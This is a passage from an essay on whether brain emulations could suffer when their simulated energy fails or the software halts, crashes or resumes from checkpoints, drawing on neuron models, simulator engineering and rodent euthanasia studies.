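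Stopping the solver would prevent the discharge even if the pumps had already failed. If an operator halted Zandt's neuron 20 seconds into the run, its voltage would stay at about −54 millivolts. But anyone who resumed the run would have to turn the pumps back on first, or the neuron would start firing about nine seconds later.

### Neurons and networks that depend on oxygen

In Zandt's model, the pumps stop because the modeler sets them to zero. In other models, the pumps depend on oxygen and slow down on their own when it runs short. Wei, Ullah and Schiff built such a model in *Unification of neuronal spikes, seizures, and spreading depression* (2014). The same equations produced normal spikes, seizures, temporary depolarizations like those behind migraine aura, and the terminal wave when they varied only the potassium and oxygen around the neuron.

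Ullah, Wei and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Cell Volume in the Dynamics of Seizure, Spreading Depression*, then allowed the neuron to swell. With raised potassium around the cell, its radius grew from 4.82 to 4.84 micrometres during a seizure, which was enough to push it into a temporary depolarization. A change of less than 1% in a cell's radius can therefore alter how it fails, and an emulation that ignored swelling might go through different states from the original brain.

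Dutta, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms underlying pathological cortical bursts during metabolic depletion*, extended an earlier single-cell model from *Oxygen and Seizure Dynamics* to a network of 320 excitatory and 80 inhibitory neurons. Each neuron receives signals from about 80 others. The maximum strength of its pumps, ρ, depends on the oxygen around it, in milligrams per litre:

ρ = ρ_max / (1 + e^((20 − [O₂])/3))

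The pumps can reach 98% of their full strength at 32 milligrams per litre, half at 20, and only about 3% at 10. They also use up oxygen as they work:

d[O₂]/dt = −αλ(P + P_glia) + ε([O₂]supply − [O₂])

The first term is the oxygen that the pumps of the neuron and its glia consume, and the second is the oxygen that diffuses in from the blood. The constants α, λ and ε set the rates. A neuron that fires a lot takes in more sodium, which makes its pumps work harder and reduces the oxygen available to them.

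With plenty of oxygen, the network stays active without any input, and its neurons fire irregularly and mostly out of sync. When oxygen runs short, the outcome depends on the potassium level. At normal levels the network goes silent. At moderately raised levels it has seizures that involve almost every neuron, and at high levels it produces bursts separated by long silences. Each burst uses up oxygen, and the next cluster of bursts starts only after the supply recovers.

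Dutta and colleagues compared these bursts with EEGs from 17 babies who had been deprived of oxygen at birth, looking for the oxygen and potassium settings that best reproduced each baby's recording. In the babies who recovered well, these settings tended to move towards normal over time, while in the others they tended to stay abnormal. Both groups had exceptions, and the team did not measure the babies' oxygen or potassium directly, so the match is encouraging but doesn't prove that the model has the right mechanism.

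The network is also more fragile than a brain. In one test, its activity survived one second of severe oxygen loss, but after a two-second loss it collapsed some time after the oxygen had returned. The pumps had overcorrected, removing so much potassium from around the neurons that their voltage became too negative for them to keep each other firing. The collapsed network would look dead on an EEG, although its neurons still had their charge. Rats' brains can recover after minutes without oxygen, so an emulation's failure to restart after a brief energy loss might be a flaw in the model.

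Dutta and colleagues compare the brief synchronised firing just before the simulated network falls silent to the wave of death. In rats, however, that wave comes well after the silence begins, so the network's last burst more closely resembles the earlier surge of fast activity.

### Models with energy but no ions

Simpler networks can include an energy supply without tracking ions. *Network Model With Reduced Metabolic Rate Predicts Spatial Synchrony of Neuronal Activity* (Joo, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, and made them depend on ATP. When ATP production fell, the neurons fired less and the network switched slowly between activity and silence. This resembles the slow waves in an animal losing oxygen, but terminal depolarization doesn't follow because these neurons have no stored ions to lose.

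In models this simple, the effect of an energy shortage depends heavily on the modeller's choices. *Simple models including energy and spike constraints reproduce complex activity patterns* explains that weak pumps let sodium build up, which makes a neuron easier to excite, while low ATP opens potassium channels, which makes it harder to excite. Whether a starved neuron becomes overactive or quiet depends on the balance between these two effects. The theory in *Unveiling the role of local metabolic constraints on the structure and activity of spiking neural networks* predicts that neurons with impaired energy production will fire less and that the excitatory synapses between them will weaken. An emulation built on such rules might fade out gently, but this would not be evidence that the original brain would.

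### Which models can lose their charge

Nobody has run any of these tests on an emulation, so the conclusions here are inferences. The first is that a model can't undergo terminal depolarization unless its ion concentrations can change. Sætra and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they compared their model neuron with an older version whose concentrations were fixed. They stimulated both to fire about three times a second. The older version kept firing at that rate for the full 200-second run, while the new one fired faster and faster and went into depolarization block after about ten seconds.

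| Model | Ion concentrations | Source of the energy failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version of Sætra's neuron | Fixed | None possible | Keeps firing |
| Joo and colleagues' network | Not included | Falling ATP production | Less firing, with slow on–off cycles |
| Zandt and colleagues' neuron | Change | Pumps set to zero | Discharge from 28.7 seconds, then terminal depolarization |
| Sætra and colleagues' neuron | Change | Pumps set to zero | Burst at about 48 seconds, then terminal depolarization |
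| Wei, Ullah and Schiff's neuron | Change | Falling oxygen | Seizures, temporary depolarization or a terminal wave |
| Dutta and colleagues' network | Change | Falling oxygen | Bursts, seizures or silence |

A model neuron can undergo a terminal depolarization without an energy variable such as ATP or oxygen, as Zandt's does. Adding one only lets the pumps fail without someone turning them off. Zandt's neuron therefore belongs at level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, while the models whose pumps depend on oxygen come closer to level 6. Most neuron models keep their ion concentrations fixed, so they could not undergo a terminal depolarization.

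Sætra's comparison also shows that a neuron can lose its charge while its pumps still work, if it fires too fast for them to keep up. The limit of three spikes a second is probably too low, because the model has no glia to help clear the potassium. Even so, a fault that made part of a detailed emulation overactive might depolarize that part without any shortage of simulated energy.

### Discharges that reach working synapses

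In a real brain, synapses stop releasing transmitter before the neurons lose their charge, so the final discharge has almost no effect on other cells. The second inference is that if an emulation's pumps failed while its synapses still worked, every neuron that began to discharge would pass its spikes on to others. The neurons would probably also start discharging sooner than Zandt's isolated neuron, because signals from other cells would push them over the threshold while their voltage was still climbing.

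Builders could easily create this situation by accident. In Dutta's network, lack of oxygen weakens the pumps but does not directly affect the synapses. The team added a separate rule that weakens a neuron's output when it goes into depolarization block. Under the network's equations, a neuron stuck at −20 millivolts would otherwise hold its synapses about 91% open indefinitely. The rule cuts the neuron's effect on other cells to about 0.25% of what it would otherwise be, but the neuron can still transmit spikes before it enters the block.

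The result would not necessarily be a surge of activity, because inhibitory neurons would discharge too. Dutta's network, which has weak pumps and working synapses, goes silent at normal potassium levels and has seizures only when potassium is raised. But potassium rises as pumps fail, so a seizure is a serious possibility. Even if Sandberg is right that an emulation would probably not be conscious during a seizure, it might be conscious during the build-up, as its neurons became easier to excite and while its synapses still carried signals that a dying brain would already have lost.

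Making transmitter release depend on energy as well would fix this. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the energy that synapses need to maintain their stores of transmitter, by one estimate about 44% of the brain's total. Builders could test the order of failure on a few hundred simulated neurons, and correct it if necessary, before simulating an energy failure in anything that might be able to feel it.

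## How a running emulation can stop or fail

Most runs of an emulation would end because an operator stops the program, a machine breaks down, or an error gets into the numbers, rather than through a simulated energy failure. What the emulation goes through then depends on how much simulated time passes after the trouble starts and which states the program computes in that time. An emulation would probably run on systems similar to simulators of large spiking networks, and engineers have described how those stop and fail.

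### How a large simulation moves forward

Large simulations divide their neurons among many processors. The whole-brain simulator in *CerebroSim* (2026) runs 16 processes on each of 18,432 machines, or about 295,000 in total, and any of these processes could fail.

Most such programs advance in rounds. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) divides a round into four phases. The processors update their own neurons, sort the resulting spikes into messages, exchange the messages, and deliver the spikes to their target neurons. They work separately for most of the round, but have to wait for each other during the exchange.

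NEST, a widely used simulator, updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time by default, according to the *Simulation behavior* page of its documentation. A simulated spike takes time to reach the next neuron, and the shortest such time in the network is the minimum delay. No neuron can influence another within that interval, so each processor can advance its neurons by a whole minimum delay before exchanging spikes with the other processors. One example in the documentation sets the minimum delay to 0.5 milliseconds.

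### Why a clean halt contains no last experience

In a clean halt, the program stops between two rounds, when every neuron has reached the same simulated moment. The program computes each state from only the previous state and the inputs, which contain no information about whether the run will continue. The last state is therefore the same as it would have been if the run had continued. The emulation could feel the stop as a jolt, a fading or a moment of fear only if a later state differed because of the stop, and the program computes no later state.

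Researchers already stop and resume NEST simulations routinely. To inspect the data along the way, they can simulate 200 milliseconds in 20 pieces of 10 milliseconds, a method the documentation describes as entirely reliable. The stop after the last piece is the same operation as the 19 before it, except that nobody resumes the simulation, so if the first 19 stops are painless, it is hard to see how the last could be painful.

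The argument assumes that what an emulation feels depends only on the states the program computes. If feeling depends instead on the physical activity of the chips, what they do as they power down could also matter. The argument also covers only the halt itself. An emulation could still be in pain right up to the halt, or dread it if it knew about it beforehand.

It may also take a few tenths of a second of brain activity to feel anything, in which case a halt could cut an experience off partway. But every state before the halt would also have occurred if the run had continued, as the beginning of an ordinary experience. The emulation would either feel that beginning or, if it was too short to feel, miss a fraction of a second of experience.

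The objection is harder to answer if what someone feels at one moment depends partly on brain activity shortly afterwards, because a halt removes that activity. The last few tenths of a second might then feel different than they would have without the halt. There is no particular reason to expect them to be painful, but the argument from the update rule doesn't rule that out.

A different objection is that the parts of an emulation may stop at different simulated moments. This happens in NEST if someone kills the program in the middle of a round, when some neurons have advanced by a minimum delay and others have not. The gap is at most one minimum delay, which is shorter than a single spike if the delay is 0.5 milliseconds. Neurons can't influence each other within that time, so those that are ahead have missed no signals from those that are behind and have computed only what they would have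 computed anyway.

Other simulators allow larger gaps. NEURON, which specialises in detailed models of single cells, can give each cell its own time step. Different cells can then be at different simulated times, which makes a saved state useless, according to NEURON's documentation. Its standard run command avoids the problem by bringing all the cells to the same moment before it stops. *OACM* (2026) proposes an "optimistic" scheme, because processors in large simulations spend much of their time waiting for each other. In such schemes, a processor carries on without checking that every earlier spike has arrived. If the program stopped suddenly, some neurons might have computed a few states without signals that were still on their way, but this small irregularity would end with the program.

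### Losing one machine in a cluster

If one machine in a synchronised cluster fails, the others reach the next exchange and wait for messages that never arrive. They may wait for hours of real time, but no simulated time passes, so the emulation is in effect paused.

The program may also abort. Most clusters pass data between processes through a standard called the Message Passing Interface (MPI). By default, an error aborts all connected processes, according to the MPI Forum's *Error Handling*. But an MPI implementation may be unable to handle some failures, so builders can't always count on an abort. For an emulation, waiting and aborting are about equally safe, because neither leaves part of the brain running without the rest.

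Features meant to make programs more robust could be more dangerous. Open MPI's *User-Level Fault Mitigation (ULFM)* describes an optional system that lets a program continue after a failure. Its processes regularly send each other signals, and the system treats a process as failed if no signal arrives from it for 10 seconds. The program can then form a new group from the surviving processes and continue. This is useful in many calculations, but an emulation that continued this way would have lost part of its brain.

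The effect of losing one machine would depend on how the builders had distributed the neurons. If they spread the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain evenly over 18,432 machines, each machine would hold about 4.7 million. Suddenly losing that many neighbouring neurons would resemble a small stroke. If the lost neurons came from all over the brain, every region would lose about one neuron in 18,000, which might make no noticeable difference. The system is off by default, so builders would have to choose to take this risk.

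### Hardware that keeps going

Some computers built for brain simulation don't wait for late messages. SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, consists of many small processors that each follow their own timer. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) used it to run a model of a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. They wanted the model to run in real time, with each 0.1-millisecond step taking 0.1 milliseconds to compute. When a processor had too many incoming spikes to handle before the end of a step, it discarded the rest and moved on to the next step.

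One processor that the team examined could handle about 26 spikes per step. It usually kept up, but lost spikes when activity peaked. Over the whole network, the runs processed 0.76% or 2.98% fewer synaptic events than a NEST simulation of the same model, depending on the kind of background input. The neurons' firing rates, the regularity of their spikes and the correlations between them still matched NEST's results well. Losses of this size therefore seem fairly harmless, although they would fall in the simulated brain's most active moments, and similar statistics don't guarantee similar experiences.

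Messages can also get lost. *SpiNNTools* (2018), which describes the machine's software, explains that the hardware can hold only one dropped message for resending. If it drops a second message before resending the first, the second is permanently lost. The software counts these losses but reports them only at the end of the run.

In the newer SpiNNaker2, a processor that has not finished one step when the next is due completes the old step first. Until it catches up, it lags behind the others, so parts of the network exchange spikes while at different simulated moments. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) states that users learn of these delays after the simulation. SpiNNaker2 also has error-correcting memory and a better way of handling dropped messages, according to *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (2021).

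Timers can also cause errors. Processors on the same SpiNNaker board share a crystal that sets their pace, but crystals differ slightly, so the timers on different boards drift apart over a long run. Rhodes and colleagues corrected this with a timing signal every two seconds, which kept the boards within 5 microseconds of each other. Without this correction, spikes could arrive in the wrong time step, and one region of an emulation would slowly fall out of time with another.

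A power cut to the whole machine would stop everything almost at once. If only one board lost power, the others would probably keep running, since their processors follow their own timers and don't wait for missing spikes. The software treats a run as failed if a processor reports an error or hasn't finished when the run should be over, and then signals the remaining processors to stop. A processor that stalled without reporting an error might go unnoticed until the run was due to end. Rhodes's team ran the cortex model for 12 hours at a time, so that could take hours.

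Analogue hardware might not allow a clean halt. In BrainScaleS, a system that represents each neuron by its own electrical circuit, the state consists of physical voltages, which would keep changing as the circuits lost power. BrainScaleS runs 10,000 times faster than a brain, so one millisecond of this would correspond to 10 seconds of simulated time. The fading voltages might not follow the model's rules for long enough to amount to an experience, but the power being off wouldn't be enough to rule one out.

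### Corrupted memory

A cosmic ray or an ageing chip can change a number in a computer's memory without stopping the program. Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos (2024), in *SpikeFI*, deliberately introduced such faults into two spiking networks, one trained to recognise handwritten digits and the other hand gestures. They ran 189,956 tests in about three and a half days.

Most faults had little effect. In the digit network, no single faulty neuron in the first two layers noticeably reduced accuracy, and only 2% of those in the third layer did. The output layer, which has one neuron for each digit, was much more sensitive. If an output neuron died, the network could no longer recognise its digit, and accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points from 97.8%. If one got stuck firing, the network gave the same answer to everything, and accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

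Faults in synapses followed the same pattern. Setting a synapse to zero or to a strongly negative value rarely mattered much, but a strongly positive value could make the next neuron fire constantly. The team also flipped individual bits in the stored strength of a synapse. If Q converts a strength ω into an 8-bit integer, the faulty strength is

ω' = Q⁻¹(Q(ω) ⊕ 2^b)

where b is the position of the bit, from 0 to 7, and ⊕ means that the bit is flipped. Flipping the lowest bit changes the integer by 1, and flipping the highest changes it by 128. As one would expect, the higher bits did more damage.

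These networks are far simpler than brains, and no single neuron in a brain has as much influence as an output neuron in these networks. The results still suggest that a part that is stuck on is more dangerous than one that has gone silent. In an emulation, a silent patch in a region involved in pain might dull the pain, whereas a patch that fired constantly might cause pain without an injury. The program would keep running in either case, because both count as valid activity.

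### Numbers that grow without limit

Errors can also come from the equations. NEST offers a neuron model in which the voltage V shoots up exponentially at the start of a spike:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + gΔ e^((V − V_T)/Δ) + I − w

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, g and E describe the leak, I is the incoming current, and w is a slower variable that can make the neuron less excitable after it fires. V_T is the voltage at which the exponential term starts to rise sharply, and Δ sets how steep the rise is. With typical values of −50 millivolts for V_T and 2 millivolts for Δ, the exponential is 1 when V is −50 millivolts but about 72 billion when V is 0. A solver can therefore overshoot enormously if its step is slightly too large.

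*NEST implementation of the aeif models* (Plesser and Fardet, 2016) shows how large the overshoot can be. In test code that imitates NEST's method with a simpler solver, the voltage at the moment of a spike reached between 11 and 78 million millivolts, while an accurate solution gave about zero. The model then reset the voltage to −58 millivolts, as it does after every spike, and the spikes came within 0.05 milliseconds of the right time. An older method that limited the exponential kept the voltage below 21 millivolts, but its spike times were less accurate. An impossible number inside an emulation therefore does not necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong with its experience.

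A simulation can stop because its solver becomes numerically unstable. *Numerical instability in aeif_psc_alpha neuron model*, a bug report from NEST users, describes a network of 5,000 neurons that should have run for 35 milliseconds of simulated time. With one starting value for the random numbers, the program got stuck at 31 milliseconds. With another, NEST detected the problem and exited with an error message. In both cases simulated time stopped, so an emulation would have experienced nothing more.

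The worse outcome is an error that the program doesn't catch. When a calculation has no meaningful answer, such as infinity minus infinity, computers store a special value called "not a number". Any sum that includes this value is also "not a number". A neuron whose voltage took this value would usually stop firing, because the test for whether the voltage has crossed the threshold would always fail. In a detailed emulation, the error could spread through anything that cells share, such as the potassium in the fluid around them. A growing part of the brain might then stop firing while the rest kept working and could notice the loss.

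### Losing the body or the senses

An emulation needs input, and much of it would come from a simulated body and surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues mention zebrafish models with simulated bodies that reproduce the optomotor response, in which a fish follows a moving scene. If the body ran as a separate program, it could crash while the brain kept running.

If the simulated body crashed while the brain kept running normally, the result could be one of the worst faults. What the emulation felt would depend on how the program handled the missing input. If it sent zeros, the emulation might suddenly be blind, deaf and numb. If it kept repeating the last values, the world would seem to freeze, and the emulation could neither move nor look away. If those values included a signal that carbon dioxide in the blood was high, the emulation might be left with a feeling of suffocation that no breath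 could relieve. A person who suffocates loses consciousness within minutes, but the emulation would have no shortage of oxygen to make it pass out.

Builders could prevent this by making the brain wait for the body, as processors in a cluster wait for each other. SpiNNaker's software notifies outside programs whenever it pauses or resumes a simulation, so that they can stay synchronized. An emulation would also need a rule that paused the brain whenever its body stopped responding.

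### How long an emulation is exposed

The table sorts these events by what follows the fault.

| Event | Simulated time after the fault | What the model goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Clean halt | None | Nothing |
| Program killed in the middle of a round | At most one minimum delay | A few ordinary updates in some neurons |
| Machine lost, others wait or abort | At most one minimum delay | The same |
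| Machine or board lost, others continue | Until someone stops the run | A brain with a part missing |
| Late or dropped spikes | Until someone stops the run | Slightly weakened signals, mostly at peaks of activity |
| Corrupted memory | Until someone stops the run | Often nothing noticeable; sometimes silent or overactive parts |
| Numerical error, program hangs or exits | None, or close to it | Nothing further |
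| Numerical error, undetected | Until someone stops the run | Distorted activity or spreading silence |
| Body or senses lost, brain continues | Until someone stops the run | A working brain with missing or frozen input |

The serious risk lies in the faults that leave the model running. For these, a simple formula gives the amount of simulated time that an emulation spends in a faulty state:

exposure = detection delay × speed × number of copies

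The detection delay is the clock time from the start of the fault until the program stops, including the time an operator takes to respond. An emulation's speed is the number of simulated seconds it runs per second of clock time. At a speed of 100, a two-second delay exposes one copy to 200 seconds of simulated time, more than three times the roughly one minute a rat's cortex takes to fall silent after its oxygen supply fails.

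Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, compared how fast different machines can run the square-millimetre cortex model that Rhodes's team used. When the model appeared in 2014, a second of its activity took several minutes to compute. By 2023 a system called neuroAIx, made of 35 reprogrammable chips, ran it at 20 times real-time speed, and the field's next goal is 100 times. BrainScaleS is much faster, but so far only a reduced version of the model fits on it. The table below applies the formula to one copy at each speed. The 10-second delay is how long Open MPI waits by default before declaring a process dead, and its documentation suggests 0.1 seconds for systems where failures are common.

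| System | Speed | 0.1-second delay | 2-second delay | 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex model on Fugaku | 1/32 | 0.003 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| SpiNNaker | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| neuroAIx | 20 | 2 seconds | 40 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Next goal | 100 | 10 seconds | 200 seconds | 17 minutes |
| BrainScaleS, reduced model | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 5.6 hours | 28 hours |

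None of these systems runs a whole brain at such speeds, and the cortex model uses very simple neurons, so a detailed emulation would be much slower on the same hardware. The figures also measure time spent in a faulty state, and the emulation might not suffer throughout it, because it might be unconscious for much of that time or the fault might be too small to feel.

The number of copies should include only those that share the fault. A broken chip would usually affect one copy, but a programming error could affect all of them. If 1,000 copies each spent 200 seconds in a faulty state, their combined time in that state would be more than two days. Adding their times together assumes that each copy counts separately, which is disputed when the copies are identical.

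Faster alarms would help, but their speed is limited. Open MPI's system may give false alarms if it waits less than about 10 milliseconds, which is 100 seconds of simulated time at BrainScaleS's speed. A better solution is to build the check into the simulation, so that the program can't compute the next tenth of a second of simulated time until it has confirmed that every part is present and every value plausible. The emulation would then be exposed to any fault the check can recognise for at most a tenth of a simulated second, however fast it runs.

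Such checks take time, and engineers are trying hard to reduce it. At 100 times real speed, a 0.1-millisecond step has to finish in one microsecond. Senk and colleagues point out that a message takes about half a microsecond to cross a modern cluster network and 5 microseconds to cross an older one. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) reports that NEST's developers have removed much of the waiting between threads, the parallel strands of work within a process. NEST still exchanges spikes in common rounds, but a simulator that gave up those rounds for speed would also lose what makes it stop safely when a machine fails.

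### Checkpoints and what a resumed run would remember

To make a checkpoint, a program pauses at one simulated moment and copies the whole state to memory or a file. To resume, it loads the copy and continues applying the update rule. An example in NEURON's documentation saves a model's state at 5 milliseconds, runs the model to 10, restores the saved state, and checks that the voltage and two concentrations match their saved values. Arbor, a newer simulator for detailed neuron models, can also save a running simulation and reload it.

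Large models need more elaborate tools. NEURON's *BBSaveState* is designed for files of many gigabytes and thousands of processors, and it can restore a model on a different number of processors than were used when it was saved. If a machine broke, operators could abort the run and resume from the last checkpoint on the remaining machines, without losing any neurons.

An emulation's memories would be part of its state, mostly in the strengths of its synapses. An emulation resumed from a checkpoint would therefore have the memories it had then and none from later. Suppose operators save an emulation every simulated hour, and a fault begins 40 minutes after the last save and lasts 200 seconds. The resumed emulation would remember neither the fault nor the 40 minutes before it. It would continue mid-thought from the save, and might discover the gap only by checking a clock or being told.

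If the operators saved the state after a fault began, they would save the fault too. The risk is greatest with corrupted memory, which can go unnoticed for a long time, so operators would need to keep several older checkpoints.

A checkpoint can also be incomplete. Before version 8.1, NEURON's basic save function left out reaction–diffusion states, such as the concentrations of substances that spread through a cell. An emulation restored from such a file might have the right voltages but the wrong ion concentrations, and some of its neurons could start close to firing uncontrollably. The current version is meant to reproduce the original run exactly, but the documentation advises users to test this, because a simulation may depend on things the function doesn't save.

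Plesser, one of NEST's developers, told a user that restoring a saved network in NEST loses the position in the random number sequence and the internal state of some solvers. The resumed run will gradually diverge from the original. This probably matters little for distress, since the brain might have taken the new course anyway.

Restoring an emulation's connections without its activity could be much worse. When researchers first ran the square-millimetre cortex model, they started its neurons at mismatched voltages. More than 4,000 of the 77,169 neurons fired in the first 0.1-millisecond step, compared with about 25 per step once the network had settled. Two more waves of heavy firing followed before then. Rhodes and colleagues chose better starting voltages, but over 100 spikes still reached some processors in the first step, about four times what they could handle. Researchers usually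 discard the first second of such a run as a warm-up, but an emulation restored this way might have to live through it.

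## Comparing ways to stop a living brain

Nobody has compared ways of halting an emulation, but animal welfare scientists and surgeons have spent decades comparing ways of stopping living brains. The scientists want to kill laboratory animals with as little suffering as possible. The surgeons sometimes stop all activity in a patient's brain and later restart it, which is the closest thing in medicine to halting and resuming an emulation.

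### Decapitation in awake and anaesthetised rats

Some laboratories kill rats with a guillotine because it leaves no drugs or gases in the tissue they study. Whether this is humane depends on how long the severed head can feel anything. To find out, van Rijn, Krijnen and colleagues (*Decapitation in Rats*, 2011) recorded the EEGs of nine awake rats and eight rats anesthetized with isoflurane before and after decapitation.

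The signals faded along an exponential curve. The team was most interested in activity at 13 to 100 cycles a second, which it took as a sign that an animal can perceive things, including pain. The strength of this fast activity t seconds after the cut was about

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(−t/3.7)

where P₀ is its strength just before the cut. It therefore halved every 3.7 seconds. The EEG as a whole faded more slowly, and in the awake rats it took about 17 seconds to reach silence, which the team defined as 10% or less of the original strength. A large slow wave, which Zandt and colleagues later explained by neurons losing their charge, followed at 52 seconds in the awake rats and 85 seconds in the anaesthetised ones.

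Van Rijn and colleagues concluded that the rats were unconscious within three to four seconds. This assumes that a rat is unconscious once its fast activity has halved. They based this threshold on eight sleeping rats, whose fast activity was 78% as strong as when they were awake. Because sleep is not deep unconsciousness, they chose a lower threshold of 50% to be cautious.

The sleeping rats show that an animal can be mostly unaware while its fast activity is still strong, but not that an animal feels nothing once its fast activity has halved. A brain that is losing its blood may also differ from a sleeping one in other ways. The choice of threshold makes a big difference because, according to the formula, fast activity takes 1.3 seconds to fall to 78%, 7.4 seconds to fall to 25% and 12.3 seconds to fall to 10%.

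The starting level is also questionable. In the last ten seconds before the cut, while the awake rats lay restrained with their heads in the guillotine, their EEGs grew about 30% stronger. The team doesn't explain this, but the rats may have been alarmed. If the fast activity rose by the same amount, it would have taken about five seconds to fall to half its level before the rise.

The anaesthetised rats are harder to explain. Before the cut, their EEGs alternated between strong bursts and near silence, unlike those of the awake rats. Afterwards, the two groups' signals were about equally strong and faded at the same rate. Van Rijn and colleagues suggest that the strength of the EEG may be a poor guide to consciousness, or that the cut may be such a powerful stimulus that it briefly wakes an anaesthetised rat. To support the second explanation, they cite an experiment in which a painful stimulus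 sharply raised the complexity of a deeply anaesthetised animal's EEG.

If the EEG's strength is a poor guide, the 3.7-second figure loses its basis. Anaesthesia may not protect the rats from feeling the cut if the cut wakes them. Early energy failure may also produce similar activity whatever the brain was doing before. The groups were small, so the team could have missed a real difference. The upper limit of about 17 seconds holds up best, because few researchers think a rat with a silent cortex can feel pain.

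The experiment also showed that movement can be misleading. The severed heads made chewing movements for about 15 seconds, and the hind legs of the headless bodies jerked for about a minute.

### The dispute over severed heads

Physicians argued about whether a severed head stays conscious long before anyone could record an EEG. Turner (2023), in *The Most Gentle of Lethal Methods*, traces the dispute to the French Revolution, when the government adopted the guillotine as a painless method of execution. In 1803 medical students shouted at seven freshly severed heads and saw no reaction. In 1905 a doctor called an executed man's name and reported that the eyes lifted and looked at him. Turner doesn't count such stories as scientific evidence.

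The modern dispute began in 1975, when Mikeska and Klemm recorded the EEGs of six paralysed rats after decapitation. The signals looked like those of an aroused animal for 13.6 seconds on average and disappeared after about 27. Mikeska and Klemm took the early activity as a sign of discomfort and pain. According to Turner, the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, soon advised against decapitation and recommended that anyone who had to use the method drop the head into liquid nitrogen at once.

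Critics replied that the same fast activity occurs in dreaming sleep and under deep anaesthesia, so it can't prove that an animal is in pain. In 1991 Derr calculated that within 2.7 seconds the oxygen in a rat's severed head would fall too low to support consciousness. A year later Holson put the limit at three to six seconds. The AVMA withdrew its objection in 2000.

Derr's figure comes from a calculation about oxygen, not from observing when animals lose consciousness. When Rossen and colleagues used a neck cuff to cut off blood flow to healthy men's brains, the men stayed conscious for about seven seconds. The comparison is imperfect because the cuff left blood in the men's brains, while decapitation drains it, and because rats' brains use up oxygen faster. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that consciousness always ends within three seconds.

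Later experiments have not settled the question. In 2007 Cartner and colleagues found that the visual cortex of anaesthetised mice responded significantly less to flashes of light 10 to 15 seconds after decapitation. In 2013 another group decapitated ten lightly anaesthetised rats and found that their EEGs sped up for nearly 10 seconds, much as calves' EEGs do when a slaughterer cuts their throats. The activity had vanished within 15 seconds. The speeding up suggests that signals about the injury reached the cortex, a process called nociception. The recordings can't show whether the rats felt pain, the conscious experience that such signals can cause.

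*A Good Death?* (Hawkins, Prescott and colleagues, 2016), a report on a meeting of researchers, vets and regulators in Newcastle, concludes that decapitation may cause unconsciousness quite quickly, but with some conscious pain first. It also warns against relying on averages. In Mikeska and Klemm's experiment, the early activity lasted 5.6 seconds in one rat and 29.5 in another. If it did indicate pain, the second rat suffered for more than twice the average of 13.6 seconds. *A review of methods used to kill laboratory rodents* (Clarkson, Martin and McKeegan, 2022) recommends using the longer estimates until someone resolves the dispute.

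A rat probably loses consciousness within a few seconds of decapitation, and 15 to 17 seconds is a reasonable cautious upper limit. These figures don't apply to every species. Turner mentions eels whose severed heads showed signs of life for up to eight hours. Many fish tolerate low oxygen far better than mammals do, so the AVMA doesn't consider decapitation alone humane for them. Fish larvae are among the animals most likely to be emulated first, and a detailed fish emulation might stay active much longer after its simulated energy supply failed than a rat's brain does after decapitation.

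### Gases that animals try to escape

Laboratories kill more rodents with carbon dioxide than with any other method. They usually let the gas flow slowly into a chamber, because high concentrations hurt. Carbon dioxide forms an acid on the moist surfaces of the eyes and nose, and people find it painful at concentrations above about 50%.

To test whether lower concentrations of carbon dioxide bother rats and mice, researchers put food in the chamber and leave the exit open. The animals abandon the food when the concentration reaches about 12 to 18%, even if they have not eaten for a day. In other tests, the only exit leads to a brightly lit space, which rodents normally avoid, but they always leave. People who breathe the gas at 7.5% for some time become anxious, and a single breath at 35% can cause panic in susceptible people.

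It is possible to estimate how long a trapped animal stays conscious in gas it would rather escape. Hawkins and colleagues describe a chamber that receives a fifth of its volume in carbon dioxide each minute. If the gas mixes evenly, its concentration after t minutes is

c(t) = 1 − e^(−0.2t)

The formula gives a concentration of 12% after 38 seconds and 18% after 60. The rats lost consciousness after 156 seconds, when the formula gives 41% and the measured concentration was 39%. They were therefore conscious for about a minute and a half to two minutes after the point when rats would normally leave.

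A faster flow would shorten this period but expose the animal to higher concentrations while it was still awake. Researchers disagree about which is worse. The AVMA's 2020 guidelines raised the recommended flow for rodents from 10–30% of the chamber's volume per minute to 30–70%.

Argon doesn't form acid, and animals breathing it can still exhale their own carbon dioxide. It kills by replacing the oxygen in the air. Rats left a chamber filling with argon when oxygen had fallen to 6.8% on average, and mice left at 8.6%, compared with about 21% in ordinary air. Rodents therefore seem to find low oxygen itself unpleasant while they can still walk away. Leaving carbon dioxide out of an emulated rat might not prevent a feeling of suffocation if its simulated body could still sense low oxygen.

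Rats and mice usually tolerate anaesthetic gases better. More than half of those exposed to one for the first time stayed in the chamber until they collapsed, although they could have left. On later exposures they left sooner and more often. In an unpublished experiment, Huw Golledge and colleagues tested whether rats remember such exposures as unpleasant. They repeatedly confined rats in a distinctive chamber with carbon dioxide, argon or the anaesthetic isoflurane until the rats were about to lose consciousness. When the rats could later choose where to go, they avoided that chamber, whichever gas they had breathed there. They may have disliked losing consciousness, or they may have remembered feeling ill as they woke.

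Trying to calm the animals first can add stress. In one study, researchers injected mice with a sedative before exposing them to carbon dioxide, but the stress of the handling and injection seemed to cancel out the benefit.

### Speed and reliability

A method that is fast when it works can still cause a lot of suffering if it often fails. In Cartner's experiment, dislocating a mouse's neck reduced the responses of its visual cortex within 5 to 10 seconds, faster than decapitation did. But Clarkson and colleagues report that dislocation failed 21% of the time in another study. Even with the most successful technique tested there, two of 22 anaesthetised mice kept breathing for more than three minutes. If those two mice had been awake, they might have been injured and still conscious.

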